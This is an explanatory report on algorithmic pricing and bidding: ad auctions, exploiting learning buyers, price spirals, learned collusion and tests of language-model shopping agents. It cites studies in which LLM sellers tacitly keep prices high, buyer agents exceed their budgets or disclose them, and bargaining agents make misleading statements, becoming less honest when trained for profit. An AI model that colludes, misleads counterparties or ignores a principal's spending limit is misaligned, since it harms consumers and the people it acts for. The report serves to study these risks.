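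These are allegations rather than court findings. For a ruling in September 2022, a federal judge in New York assumed they were true and described a secretive process that misled advertisers and publishers. But he decided that the states hadn't plausibly shown harm to competition, because an auction owner's dishonesty about its own product doesn't by itself break antitrust law. In *SkinnySchool LLC et al v. Google LLC* (2024), the same court dismissed private plaintiffs' claims about the program. The states also argued that the program broke their laws against deceptive trade practices, and in June 2025 a judge in Texas ruled that a jury should hear their case (Miller, 2025, *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims*).

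Personal price floors remove an advertiser's reason to bid its full value in a second-price auction. If a firm values a click at $2 and bids that amount, and the best rival bids $1.20, the firm gains 80 cents per click. Once its floor rises to $1.99, the firm gains 1 cent. A program that raises its bid after every loss makes this worse, because the auction's owner can see from each raise that the advertiser will pay more.

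Variable bids have a similar effect. According to an internal Google email published by the US Justice Department, the company's automated bids varied widely from one ad space to the next, so publishers could earn more by setting a separate floor for each buyer. The writer expected this incentive to disappear with first-price auctions, where the winner already pays its full bid. Google announced a move to first-price auctions in 2019. An advertiser that bids too much in such an auction pays the excess even if there is no floor.

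Bellack wrote that Google gave buyers the floor, or minimum price, with each invitation to bid. An advertiser that receives the floor can check whether it follows the advertiser's own past bids. It could lower its bids on a random sample of similar ad spaces for a few weeks, then compare the floors there with those on the rest. If floors fall only where the advertiser bid less, they probably depend on its bidding, but a fall everywhere may mean that demand has dropped.

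Outsiders can't yet check the auction code in Google's ad server, the software that publishers use to choose which ad to show. On September 2, 2026, a federal judge in Virginia rejected a proposal to make Google publish the server's final auction logic, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

Keeping to a budget doesn't prove that the price was fair. *Learning to Price against a Budget and ROI Constrained Buyer* (2021) studies a seller who repeatedly sets a price for a buyer with a budget and a minimum return on its spending. In one version, the buyer always makes its best response, and the seller's average loss from not knowing the ideal price shrinks toward zero over time. The buyer meets both requirements throughout, so a report covering only those requirements wouldn't show that the seller had learned how much it could charge.

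### Exploiting a buyer that learns from averages

Some bidding programs learn by trying different bids and favoring those with the best results so far. A common standard for such programs is no regret, which means that over a long run the program does almost as well as it would have by always repeating the best single bid. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) showed in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller can still take nearly everything that a program meeting this standard might have gained.

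Their result applies to mean-based programs, which almost never choose a bid whose total past payoff is clearly below that of another. Several popular learning methods are mean-based, including EXP3, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader. If a bid did well long ago, these programs can keep choosing it even after it starts to do badly.

In their example, scaled up to dollars, a seller offers one click in each of 600 rounds. The click is worth $1 to the buyer half the time, $2 a quarter of the time and $4 a quarter of the time, for an average of $2. The buyer knows the value before it bids and learns separately for each value. At a fixed price of $1, $2 or $4, the seller earns an average of $1 a round, or $600 in total.

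Suppose the seller lets the buyer bid either nothing or $4. For the first 300 rounds, a $4 bid wins the click for free, and for the last 300, the buyer pays the full $4 for it.

- When the click is worth $4, the buyer bids $4 throughout, since it never pays more than the click is worth.
- When the click is worth $2, bidding $4 gains $2 a round in the first half and loses $2 a round in the second. The total stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer keeps bidding.
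- When the click is worth $1, bidding $4 gains $1 a round and then loses $3 a round. The earlier gains run out after round 400, and the buyer stops.

From round 301 to round 400 the buyer therefore buys every click at $4, and from then on it buys half of them. The seller collects $400 in each period, for a total of $800. The seller can collect almost all of the $1,200 that the clicks are worth by offering more bids with carefully timed free and expensive periods, as long as the run is long enough. The scheme works whatever the buyer's values are, so the seller doesn't need to know them.

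| Seller's method | Buyer's learning rule | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed price | Any no-regret rule | About $600 |
| Free for 300 rounds, then $4 | Mean-based, may bid above its value | $800 |
| Full version with more bids | Mean-based, may bid above its value | Almost $1,200 |
| First-price auction with a falling floor | Mean-based, never bids above its value | $700 |
| Any method | Braverman and colleagues' resistant rule | About $600 at most |

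A buyer that never bids more than a click is worth avoids the free-click trap, but it can still pay more than it needs to. In the fourth row, a $2 bid always wins and costs $2, while a $1 bid loses for the first 200 rounds and then wins at $1. When a click is worth $4, the $2 bid keeps the better record through the last round, even though a $1 bid would have won from round 201 onward.

Braverman and colleagues also designed a learning rule that resists these methods. For each value of a click, the program compares its results with those of every fixed bid and with those of bidding as it does when a click is worth less. In the example, the program stops bidding on $1 clicks after round 400. Under the resistant rule, it would learn from this to stop bidding on $2 clicks too, instead of losing $2 a round. Over many rounds, a seller can't earn much more from a buyer using this rule than by charging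 the best fixed price. If several buyers use it, the seller can do no better than with the best standard auction.

The extraction theorem assumes a single buyer and a seller who can change the rules every round. Extraction is much harder with several bidders, because giving ads away often sends them to the wrong advertiser. The theorem is a mathematical result, and Braverman and colleagues don't claim that any ad platform runs such a scheme. They cite a study by Denis Nekipelov and colleagues, which found that most bidders on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, behaved consistently with no-regret learning. They also mention anecdotal evidence that search engines' price floors change over time even when only one advertiser bids on a term. An advertiser bidding on its own brand name may be the only bidder.

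### Overspending on Meta in 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on April 23, 2023, a fault began to affect ads on Facebook and, to a lesser extent, Instagram. Meta reported "higher variability in spend and delivery" in a status notice, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). Many advertisers spent a whole day's budget within hours. One online shop spent $13,000 in three hours with no results, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*.

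The platform's fault started the overspending by concentrating the day's ads in the morning. Advertisers who would normally have bid at different times then competed with each other, and this ordinary auction competition raised prices. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* cites figures on 3,000 advertisers from the analytics firm Varos, whose chief executive called the episode a "bidding war for nothing." About 36% of the advertisers paid at least twice the usual price per thousand views, and another third saw significant increases.

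Many advertisers were exposed because they relied on cost caps, rather than budgets, to limit their spending. A cost cap limits how much an advertiser pays for a result, such as a sale. AdExchanger's *How Meta has or hasn't responded to a major account overspend error* explains that advertisers with cost caps often set very high daily budgets so that a campaign wouldn't run out of budget on a profitable morning. They never expected to spend the full amount, but when the fault disabled the cost caps, the budget was the only limit left. A shop that normally spent $400 a day under a budget of $5,000 could then spend the whole $5,000.

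Meta's daily budget wasn't a hard limit either. PhoneArena's *Meta's ad platform experiences huge glitch wiping out some customers' advertising budgets* reported that the company allowed itself at the time to exceed a daily budget by up to 25%, and that it said it had no evidence the fault had pushed spending past this margin. The shop in the example could therefore have spent $6,250 without breaking Meta's rules. AdExchanger disagreed with the company's account, reporting that campaigns had quickly exceeded their daily budgets.

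Some of the conflict may come from measuring different things. The analytics company Triple Whale found that average spending across about 2,300 American shops was 147% higher than on a typical Sunday, according to Silicon Republic. A shop's spending can more than double without exceeding its budget if the budget is far above what the shop usually spends.

gHacks' *Meta's ad system glitch leads to overspending fury* (2023) reports that Meta also said it had no evidence of charging for ads that nobody saw, and promised credits. Refunds began on May 12, nearly three weeks later, and Search Engine Land cites a Bloomberg report that their size varied for no clear reason. Meta staff had suggested in emails that the company would refund only part of the spending. In AdExchanger's *More than a bug*, advertisers said they didn't expect refunds for ads that had run within their caps, however poor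 the results. One marketer couldn't get more money from his company while he waited for a refund, so he lost later sales too.

### Daily budgets and hard limits

On the large ad platforms, a daily budget is often a target for average spending. In 2017 Google began letting campaigns spend up to twice their daily budget on a busy day, as long as the month's charges stayed within about 30.4 times the daily budget. Microsoft tells advertisers that auction prices vary but that their spending is "still guided by the limits and targets" they define. This flexibility is useful because demand differs from day to day, but a $240 daily budget may not protect a firm that can't afford to spend $480 in one day.

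A hard limit, such as a spending limit on the payment card, protects the firm best if it works separately from the bidding system, because a fault in the platform's own controls may disable several of them at once. The limit also needs to be close to what the firm expects to spend. The budgets on Meta were so high that they would have given poor protection even if Meta had enforced them exactly.

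People also cause overspending. *What happens when ad spend goes wrong*, a MarTech article by an agency veteran, lists misplaced decimal points and lifetime budgets entered as daily ones among the most common causes. If someone enters the $3,000 budget for a 30-day campaign as a daily budget, the platform may spend $90,000 as instructed, even with reasonable bids and perfect pacing. When an agency runs the campaign through its own account, it pays the platform and carries the risk until it settles with the client.

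The firm can usually separate these causes by keeping its own record of budgets, bids and charges. If its bids rose before its costs did, the escalation rule is the first thing to check. If its bids stayed the same and its costs rose, the cause could be more competition, a new price floor or a platform fault, and the platform's status page and other advertisers' prices may show which. If the charges exceed a limit that the platform promised to enforce, the firm has grounds to ask for a refund. Its claim is much weaker if its own program entered the higher bids, even if a platform outage caused the program to raise them.

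## Price spirals and learned pricing between programs

Two programs that each set their price based on the other's can push prices up without limit, even when both follow sensible rules and neither has a fault. Programs that learn from experience can also settle on high prices that nobody told them to charge.

### The $23.7 million fly book

In April 2011 two Amazon sellers listed new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), a seller called profnath kept its price just below that of a seller called bordeebook, which charged about 27% more than profnath. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) gives the exact multipliers as 0.9983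 and 1.27059. Each full round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.268,

and they doubled about every three rounds.

Each pricing rule made sense by itself. A seller with a copy in stock gains by slightly undercutting its only rival. According to an AskWoody newsletter, Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller had no copy and was relying on its good reputation to attract an order. It would then have bought the rival's copy and resold it, so it had to charge more than the rival did.

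The cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91 when someone in Eisen's lab went to buy one, and the price of the other copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. Eisen watched the prices for ten days, and their rise was consistent with each seller repricing once a day. At that rate, the climb from an ordinary price of $135 to the peak would have taken about seven weeks, apparently without anyone at either business looking at the listing.

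The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook then changed its price to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much, so its rule was still running. A week later bordeebook had the only new copy on the site, at $976.98.

A maximum price in either program would have ended the spiral, as would a comparison with a price that neither program could influence. Nick Heer (2011), quoting Eisen's post under the same title, mentions 15 used copies on the same page, starting at $35.54. A rule that capped the price at ten times that of the cheapest used copy would have stopped the climb at about $355. Reducing bordeebook's markup was not a practical solution, because prices would have risen with any markup above 0.17%.

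### Working out the loop gain

The fly book's price grew by a factor of 1.268 each round. When this factor, called the loop gain, is above 1, the price keeps growing until something outside the pricing rules stops it. The same arithmetic applies to buyers that base their offers on each other's.

| First program's rule | Second program's rule | Loop gain | Rounds for the price to double |
|---|---|---|---|
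| 0.17% below the second | 27.059% above the first | 1.268 | About 3 |
| 5% above the second | 5% above the first | 1.103 | About 7 |
| 10% above the second | 5% below the first | 1.045 | About 16 |
| 10% above the second | 10% below the first | 0.99 | Never (the price slowly falls) |

Many rules also add a fixed amount. Suppose the firm offers couriers $2 plus 90% of a rival's offer, and the rival offers $3 plus 90% of the firm's. The loop gain is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both offers settle at about $25. If both programs keep their fixed amounts but copy 100% of the other's offer, the gain is 1 and each round adds $5 forever. The bids of Overture advertisers who outbid each other by a cent climbed steadily instead of accelerating because their loop gain was also 1.

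A firm can estimate the gain without seeing its rivals' code. It raises its offers by $1 at random times, measures how much the rivals' offers change, and multiplies that by how much its own program responds to a $1 change in the rivals' offers. If rivals add 90 cents and the firm's program adds $1.05 for every dollar they add, the gain is 0.945. A brief disturbance then dies out, but if one program permanently adds $1 to its offers, its price ends up about $18 higher, which is the original $1 divided by 1 minus the gain.

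### Bots that bid for a place in a block

The best-documented bidding wars between buying programs took place on Ethereum, a network that runs programs and records transactions in batches called blocks. In 2018, computers called miners assembled a new block about every 15 seconds and chose the order of its transactions. Users could offer a higher fee to have a transaction processed sooner. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, studied trading bots that used these fees to compete for profitable trades that only the first bot in line could make. They called the contests priority gas auctions, after gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work.

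One auction on November 15, 2018 began when someone apparently mistyped an order on a small exchange and offered ten times the market rate for a token. The first bot to exploit the mistake would gain 0.79 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $267. Two bots opened with bids of about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. One bot's recorded bids match a raise of exactly 15% every time, whatever its rival did. The other bot kept answering with bids about 0.2% higher. After about five seconds, the second bot led by 134.02 gwei to 133.76, and the miner used those two bids. The winner paid $5.13, and the loser paid about $1.50 for a transaction that failed.

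The bots kept raising for another eight seconds, sending 85 bids in all. By the end the winner was bidding 7,716 gwei. At that rate its trade would have cost about 0.87 ether, more than the 0.79 it stood to gain.

Bidding more than the prize is worth can be rational when the loser has to pay too. In this auction, the failed transaction used about 30% as much gas as the successful one. Suppose the prize is $100, a losing bot pays 30% of its last bid, and its bid of $90 has just been beaten. It loses $27 if it stops, but only $1.25 if it raises to $101.25 and wins. If it keeps being outbid, the same comparison favors raising to $114 and then $128, but not to $144. An automated buyer can face a similar choice if it pays for each attempt, for example through posting fees or deposits.

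Parity, then the most common Ethereum software, set a minimum raise of 12.5% by default. The minimum applied to a bot's own previous bid, so the bot could still beat its rival by a tiny amount. Six minimum raises double a bid. The time of the next block was random, so a bot couldn't wait until the last moment to bid. Waiting to see the rival's bid also took time, and Daian and colleagues proved that a bot with a slow connection can do worse by reacting than a rival does by raising blindly on a fixed schedule.

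Six monitoring computers recorded about 708 million sightings of bots' transactions over nine months. Bots had collected at least $6 million from the simplest kind of trade. In 138,948 such trades, the median winner kept 65% of the revenue after fees, though this leaves out the fees bots paid on failed attempts. Most opportunities attracted a single bot and so caused no auction. When bots competed, winners kept most of the revenue on average, though some kept almost nothing.

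The raises became smaller as the market matured, and by the end most bots raised their bids by 12.5% or 15%. Daian and colleagues interpret this as a move toward tacit cooperation, though not necessarily perfect cooperation, in which bots take turns making the smallest raise and would punish a larger one by bidding away the whole profit. There may be a simpler explanation: a bot that only needs to outbid its rival slightly has little reason to raise by more than the minimum. In a sealed auction with one bid each, by contrast, two bots that value the prize equally would each bid nearly its full value.

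Daian and colleagues predicted that sealed bids would take over if Ethereum moved to proof of stake, a system that makes the timing of blocks predictable. Many bots moved to private sealed-bid auctions run by the company Flashbots in 2021, before Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022. The 2018 data are still evidence of how programs raise bids against each other with their owners' money. They don't show how a seller would exploit such programs, because miners took the highest fee on offer.

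### Sellers that learn by trial and error

People wrote the rules that the booksellers and bots followed. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied programs that had to find their own rules. They simulated two sellers with similar products that each cost $1 to make. In every period, both sellers chose one of 15 prices, and a fixed formula determined how much shoppers bought. If each seller picks the most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about $1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about $1.92 for each.

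The sellers used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action has proved in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated the entry it had just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the weight on the future δ was 0.95. If an entry is 6.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best entry for the next situation is 6.20, then the entry's new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20) ≈ 6.03. The programs often tried random prices at first, then did so less and less.

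Calvano and colleagues measured profit on a scale where the competitive level is 0% and the monopoly level is 100%. The sellers reached 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. They couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

Economists consider high prices collusive only if sellers also have some way of punishing one who undercuts. To look for such punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. When both sellers had been charging $1.78, the rival responded by dropping to about $1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory of earlier prices or put little weight on the future, as it should if the threat of punishment was keeping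 prices up.

The weakest point is how long this takes. At a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if prices change every five minutes, though prices began to rise well before that. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but much of what the programs learned applied only to the partner they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. The measure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, so a few extra competitors reduced the problem without removing it.

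### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in nearly the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, the model received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. It was instructed to maximize long-run profit, and the instructions didn't mention cooperation or say that the rival was a program.

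Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profit. The other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was $1.69 with the reminder about undercutting. Prices were considerably higher with the version about profit, in some runs above what a monopolist would charge.

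In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. The average price was $1.79, about 22% above the competitive level. Profits were a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. Under the first set of instructions, a 10-cent cut by one seller was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period, and the effect faded over several periods. Under the second set, the other seller's cut was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues also tested whether the fear of a price war kept prices up. When they went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, prices rose by about 4 cents on a product that costs $1. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about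 the same amount. The notes therefore affect prices, but an effect of this size explains only part of the gap between $1.47 and what the agents charged.

In one experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in 300 first-price auctions for an item both valued equally. On a scale where the item is worth $100, agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments paid about $77 on average, while agents reminded that higher bids win more often paid about $99. Each version was run only 12 times, but a firm that tells its agent to focus on winning could lose most of its gain this way. Agents that hold bids down together create a legal risk instead. Fish and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned companies in 2026 that "the model did it" is not compliance with antitrust law.

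### Where learned prices hold up and where they fall

In these experiments, the two sellers were usually almost identical. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the sellers, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximize profit, and limited some agents' access to rivals' past prices.

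| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
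| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Five sellers came close to competing normally, which is encouraging for buyers. Differences in patience, data and type of program also brought prices down, but differences in ability did not. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, which seems to have made coordination easier.

Studies have found different effects of patience on prices. When Fish and colleagues told both agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, prices hardly changed, but Keppo and colleagues found that two short-sighted agents priced competitively. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and a general preference for earlier profit is a weaker instruction than a short planning horizon. They suggest that a regulator or buyer can't predict prices from a seller's stated goals.

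Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing software raised profit margins only where every local competitor had adopted it. This fits the idea that programs have to respond to each other before prices rise. But gas stations don't reveal what their software does, so the study can't show whether it learned to avoid price cuts or was designed to follow rivals.

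### Amazon's Project Nessie

A seller can keep its prices high even if its rivals' programs don't learn, as long as those programs follow its price increases. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of doing this with an algorithm called Project Nessie. In an antitrust suit filed with a group of states in September 2023, the FTC alleges that Nessie identified products for which other online shops were likely to follow a price increase. According to the suit, Amazon raised its prices on these products and kept them high once the other shops had followed. The FTC puts the cost to American shoppers at more than $1 billion.

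Suppose two shops each sell 100 toys a week for $20, and each toy costs them $15. The first shop raises its price to $22. If the second stays at $20 and the first loses 60 of its customers, the first shop's weekly profit falls from $500 to $280. If the second shop's program matches the increase and each shop loses only five customers, the first shop's profit rises to $665. The first shop can try this on thousands of products and reverse the increases that nobody follows. Many shops could have been following such increases automatically. A study of over 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, cited by Calvano and colleagues, found that more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

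Amazon says that the FTC misrepresents Nessie. It says the tool was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices down to levels Amazon couldn't sustain, and that it dropped the tool years ago because it didn't work as intended. A judge let most of the suit go ahead in 2024, but no court has decided whether the claims about Nessie are true. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides disagree over whether the trial should still begin in late March 2027. *The U.S. sues Amazon again* (Selyukh, 2026) describes a separate, newer suit by federal regulators and 22 states over what Amazon charged for advertising.

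### What a seller can learn from a predictable buyer

In nearly all of these experiments, sellers face shoppers who respond to prices by a fixed formula and never hold out for a better price or raise an offer. In the auction experiment, the buyers could adapt but the seller couldn't. *Institutional AI* (2026) mentions a rare exception, a study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents. That is closer to the firm's situation, but biases in choosing products are different from a habit of raising offers. The experiments therefore don't show how much a learning seller would extract from a buyer that raises its offers after failure.

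There is still good reason to expect such a seller to learn quickly. Q-learning has no general guarantee of success when the other side is also learning, because the best response keeps changing. If the other side follows a fixed rule, the best response stays the same, and Q-learning finds it given enough trials in every situation. A buyer that always offers $20, $40 and then $80 follows such a rule. The seller can accept or refuse each of the three offers, so its table needs six entries instead of 3,375. At 20 trials per entry, that is 120 trials instead of 67,500.

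The seller learns a policy that depends on how likely it is to lose the job by waiting. The best policy for a courier company whose cost is $15 is as follows.

| Chance that a refused job is still open at the next offer | Offer the seller learns to accept |
|---|---|
| 80% | $80 |
| 50% | $80 |
| 30% | $40 |
| 10% | $20 |

Unlike the drivers at Reagan National, this seller doesn't need anyone's cooperation. It also doesn't need to know the firm's rule or ceiling in advance, since it can find both by refusing a few offers and seeing what happens. Adding small random changes to the offers would slow the learning, but the seller would still learn to refuse, because refusing would still be profitable on average. Having more sellers would change what it learns, because a refused job would be less likely to stay open.

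A firm can also create a loop with its own past prices. Suppose its program starts each job at the price it paid for the last one and raises the offer by 20% after a refusal. If couriers learn to wait for one raise every time, each job costs 1.2 times as much as the one before. The price goes from $20 to $41 in four jobs and passes the $70 cost of a taxi on the seventh. To break the loop, the firm can base its first offer on something its own payments don't affect, such as the working time and distance or a courier company's published rates.

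## Testing a language-model buyer before it holds money

A firm can read the code of an ordinary bidding program to find out how it will raise its next offer. A language-model agent works out each offer from its instructions and the conversation so far, so the same refusal may lead to a raise of 5% in one conversation and 50% in another. The firm can learn how the agent bargains only by letting it bargain, preferably before it can spend anything. The firm needs to know how much the agent adds after a refusal, whether it ever gives up, whether it stays within its budget, and whether it lets the seller work out that budget.

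Researchers have studied all of these, mostly in simulations and often with models that are now outdated. The best models of the past year bargain well and seldom break a limit, but the tests they passed rarely required them to leave without buying.

### Keeping to the budget

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy from and sell to each other. The goods were 50 cars, electronic devices and homes with real retail prices, and GPT-4o estimated each one's wholesale cost. The buyer's instructions gave it a budget and told it to reject any higher price. The experiment used five budgets for each product: 120% of the retail price, the retail price, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, and 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no seller could agree without taking a loss, so the buyer should have bought nothing.

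The models overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. The three budgets below that price made up three fifths of the negotiations, so the rate of overspending in them is higher than the overall rate.

| Buyer model | Over budget, all negotiations | Over budget, three lower budgets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 2.8% |
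| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 19.6% |

All nine models are now old. Even among them, a model that bargained well didn't necessarily keep to its budget. OpenAI's o3 won the largest discounts but exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o judged from each conversation whether there was a deal and at what price, and it may have misread a few. Such mistakes would hardly change the result for Qwen2.5-7B, but they could account for much of a rate below 1%.

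*The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article about this research from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the agent that paid $900 for a phone on a $500 budget. The phone normally sold for $1,000, so the agent got a discount, as instructed, but ignored the limit. The article doesn't name the model, and a single example can't show how common such large violations were.

Newer models did much better in Liu, Gu and Song's *AgenticPay* (2026), a set of 111 negotiation tasks ranging from buying a used phone to buying a company. Each agent had a secret price limit. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 closed a deal in every task and never proposed a price outside the acceptable range. Gemini 3 Flash also closed every deal but went outside the range in 2.7% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, went outside the range in 10.8% of cases and ran out of time in almost half of its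 negotiations.

The supply-contract negotiations run by Liang and Xu support the same conclusion. The weakest models often accepted loss-making contracts, but mid-range models did so in only 0.6% of cases and the strongest never did. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies normally add, so the strong models avoided losses without these safeguards.

A firm that uses a leading model therefore has less to fear from simple overspending than the 2025 figures suggest. But the AgenticPay tasks were easier in that every one must have had a price that suited both sides, since two models closed every deal within both sides' limits. Zhu and colleagues found that violations became more serious when the budget was low. A budget below the seller's cost is a harder test because the only correct result is not to buy.

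### Larger budgets and higher prices

A large budget can also lead an agent to overpay while staying within it. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with the smallest budgets got discounts nearly 9 percentage points bigger than buyers with the largest, a gap sometimes quoted as 10%. On a $1,000 phone, that is almost $90. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below their budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible.

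Some of this gap would exist even if the agents had bargained equally hard at every budget. A buyer with $640 that obeys its limit can't complete a purchase at $900, so its completed purchases are bound to be cheaper. A fairer comparison would use two budgets well above the likely price.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price even though they knew what it was. This happened mostly when the budget was 120% of retail. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes did this, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller often asked for the buyer's budget early on and the buyer disclosed it. The seller then quoted a price close to that budget, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

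Zhu and colleagues write that the buyers were told not to reveal the budget unless necessary. But the full buyer prompt in their appendix doesn't mention keeping the budget secret, and only tells the agent to keep its thoughts and strategy to itself. The agents may therefore have revealed their budgets under questioning more readily than agents with a clear instruction would.

### How a seller can work out the budget

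An agent can reveal its budget without stating it. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a language model shop for wireless headphones on behalf of customers willing to pay between $50 and $500. In half of the 720 conversations, the instructions gave the amount and marked it strictly confidential. In the other half, they gave no amount and only described the customer, for example as a consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

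The estimate rose by 21 cents for every extra dollar of budget when the agent had a secret figure, and by a full dollar when the agent had a description. The average error was $92 with the secret figure and $48 with the description.

Alavi and Nozari then removed every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations. The estimate still rose by 93 cents per dollar, because the way the agent shopped revealed what kind of customer it was acting for. An agent acting for a student asks about different features and gives more weight to a $40 price difference than one acting for an audiophile. An instruction to keep the budget secret can't prevent this, since the agent has no budget figure to hide. Alavi and Nozari suggest putting an intermediary between the customer and the seller, or rotating the descriptions that agents use, though both would make the shopping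 less personal.

A firm that uses an agent to buy deliveries can leave out of its instructions anything the agent doesn't need to know. An agent told to have a two-kilogram parcel collected at noon can reveal less than one told that it works for a law firm with a court deadline.

Alavi and Nozari measured estimates rather than prices. How much a leak costs the buyer depends on whether the seller can use it, and current models are surprisingly bad at that. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five fairly recent models bargain over groceries worth a few dollars each. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint gain, according to which side knew the other's limit.

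| Model on both sides | Neither knew | Only the seller knew | Only the buyer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 35% |

When the seller knew the buyer's limit, the buyer did better by 15 to 18 percentage points, although bargaining theory predicts that such a seller will take most of the gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side set an ambitious price and the informed side made concessions toward it. The informed agents did try to take advantage of what they knew. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true statements, and 4 means complete openness. In one conversation, a seller that could have gone as low as $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

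This is a reason to doubt that every leak costs money, but leaks still matter. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to earn more from bargaining, the agents got better deals and became less honest. Training both sides together produced aggressive bargaining that favored the seller.

A seller can also learn to look for budgets. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sell one product to several buyers, each with a hidden budget, using a limited number of messages. General-purpose models tended to focus on the buyer who made the highest early bid. The trained seller learned to open with a high price, probe the buyers and use its messages on the one with the largest budget. It earned considerably more than leading general-purpose models, and its methods also worked on buyers with unfamiliar styles and budgets. An agent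 that leaks its budget may lose a lot to a seller trained this way, even if it loses little to an ordinary chatbot.

Sometimes an agent announces its spending limit. In Anthropic's Project Deal, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 posted that it wanted a bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike, and they settled on $65. In a parallel run, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the seller, and the same buyer got the bike for $38.

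The seller's model also had a large effect on the discount in the simulations by Zhu and colleagues. Changing it moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer used GPT-3.5, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when the seller used GPT-3.5. Someone deploying a buyer can choose only the buyer's model, so upgrading it may help less than they expect.

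### What agents do after a refusal

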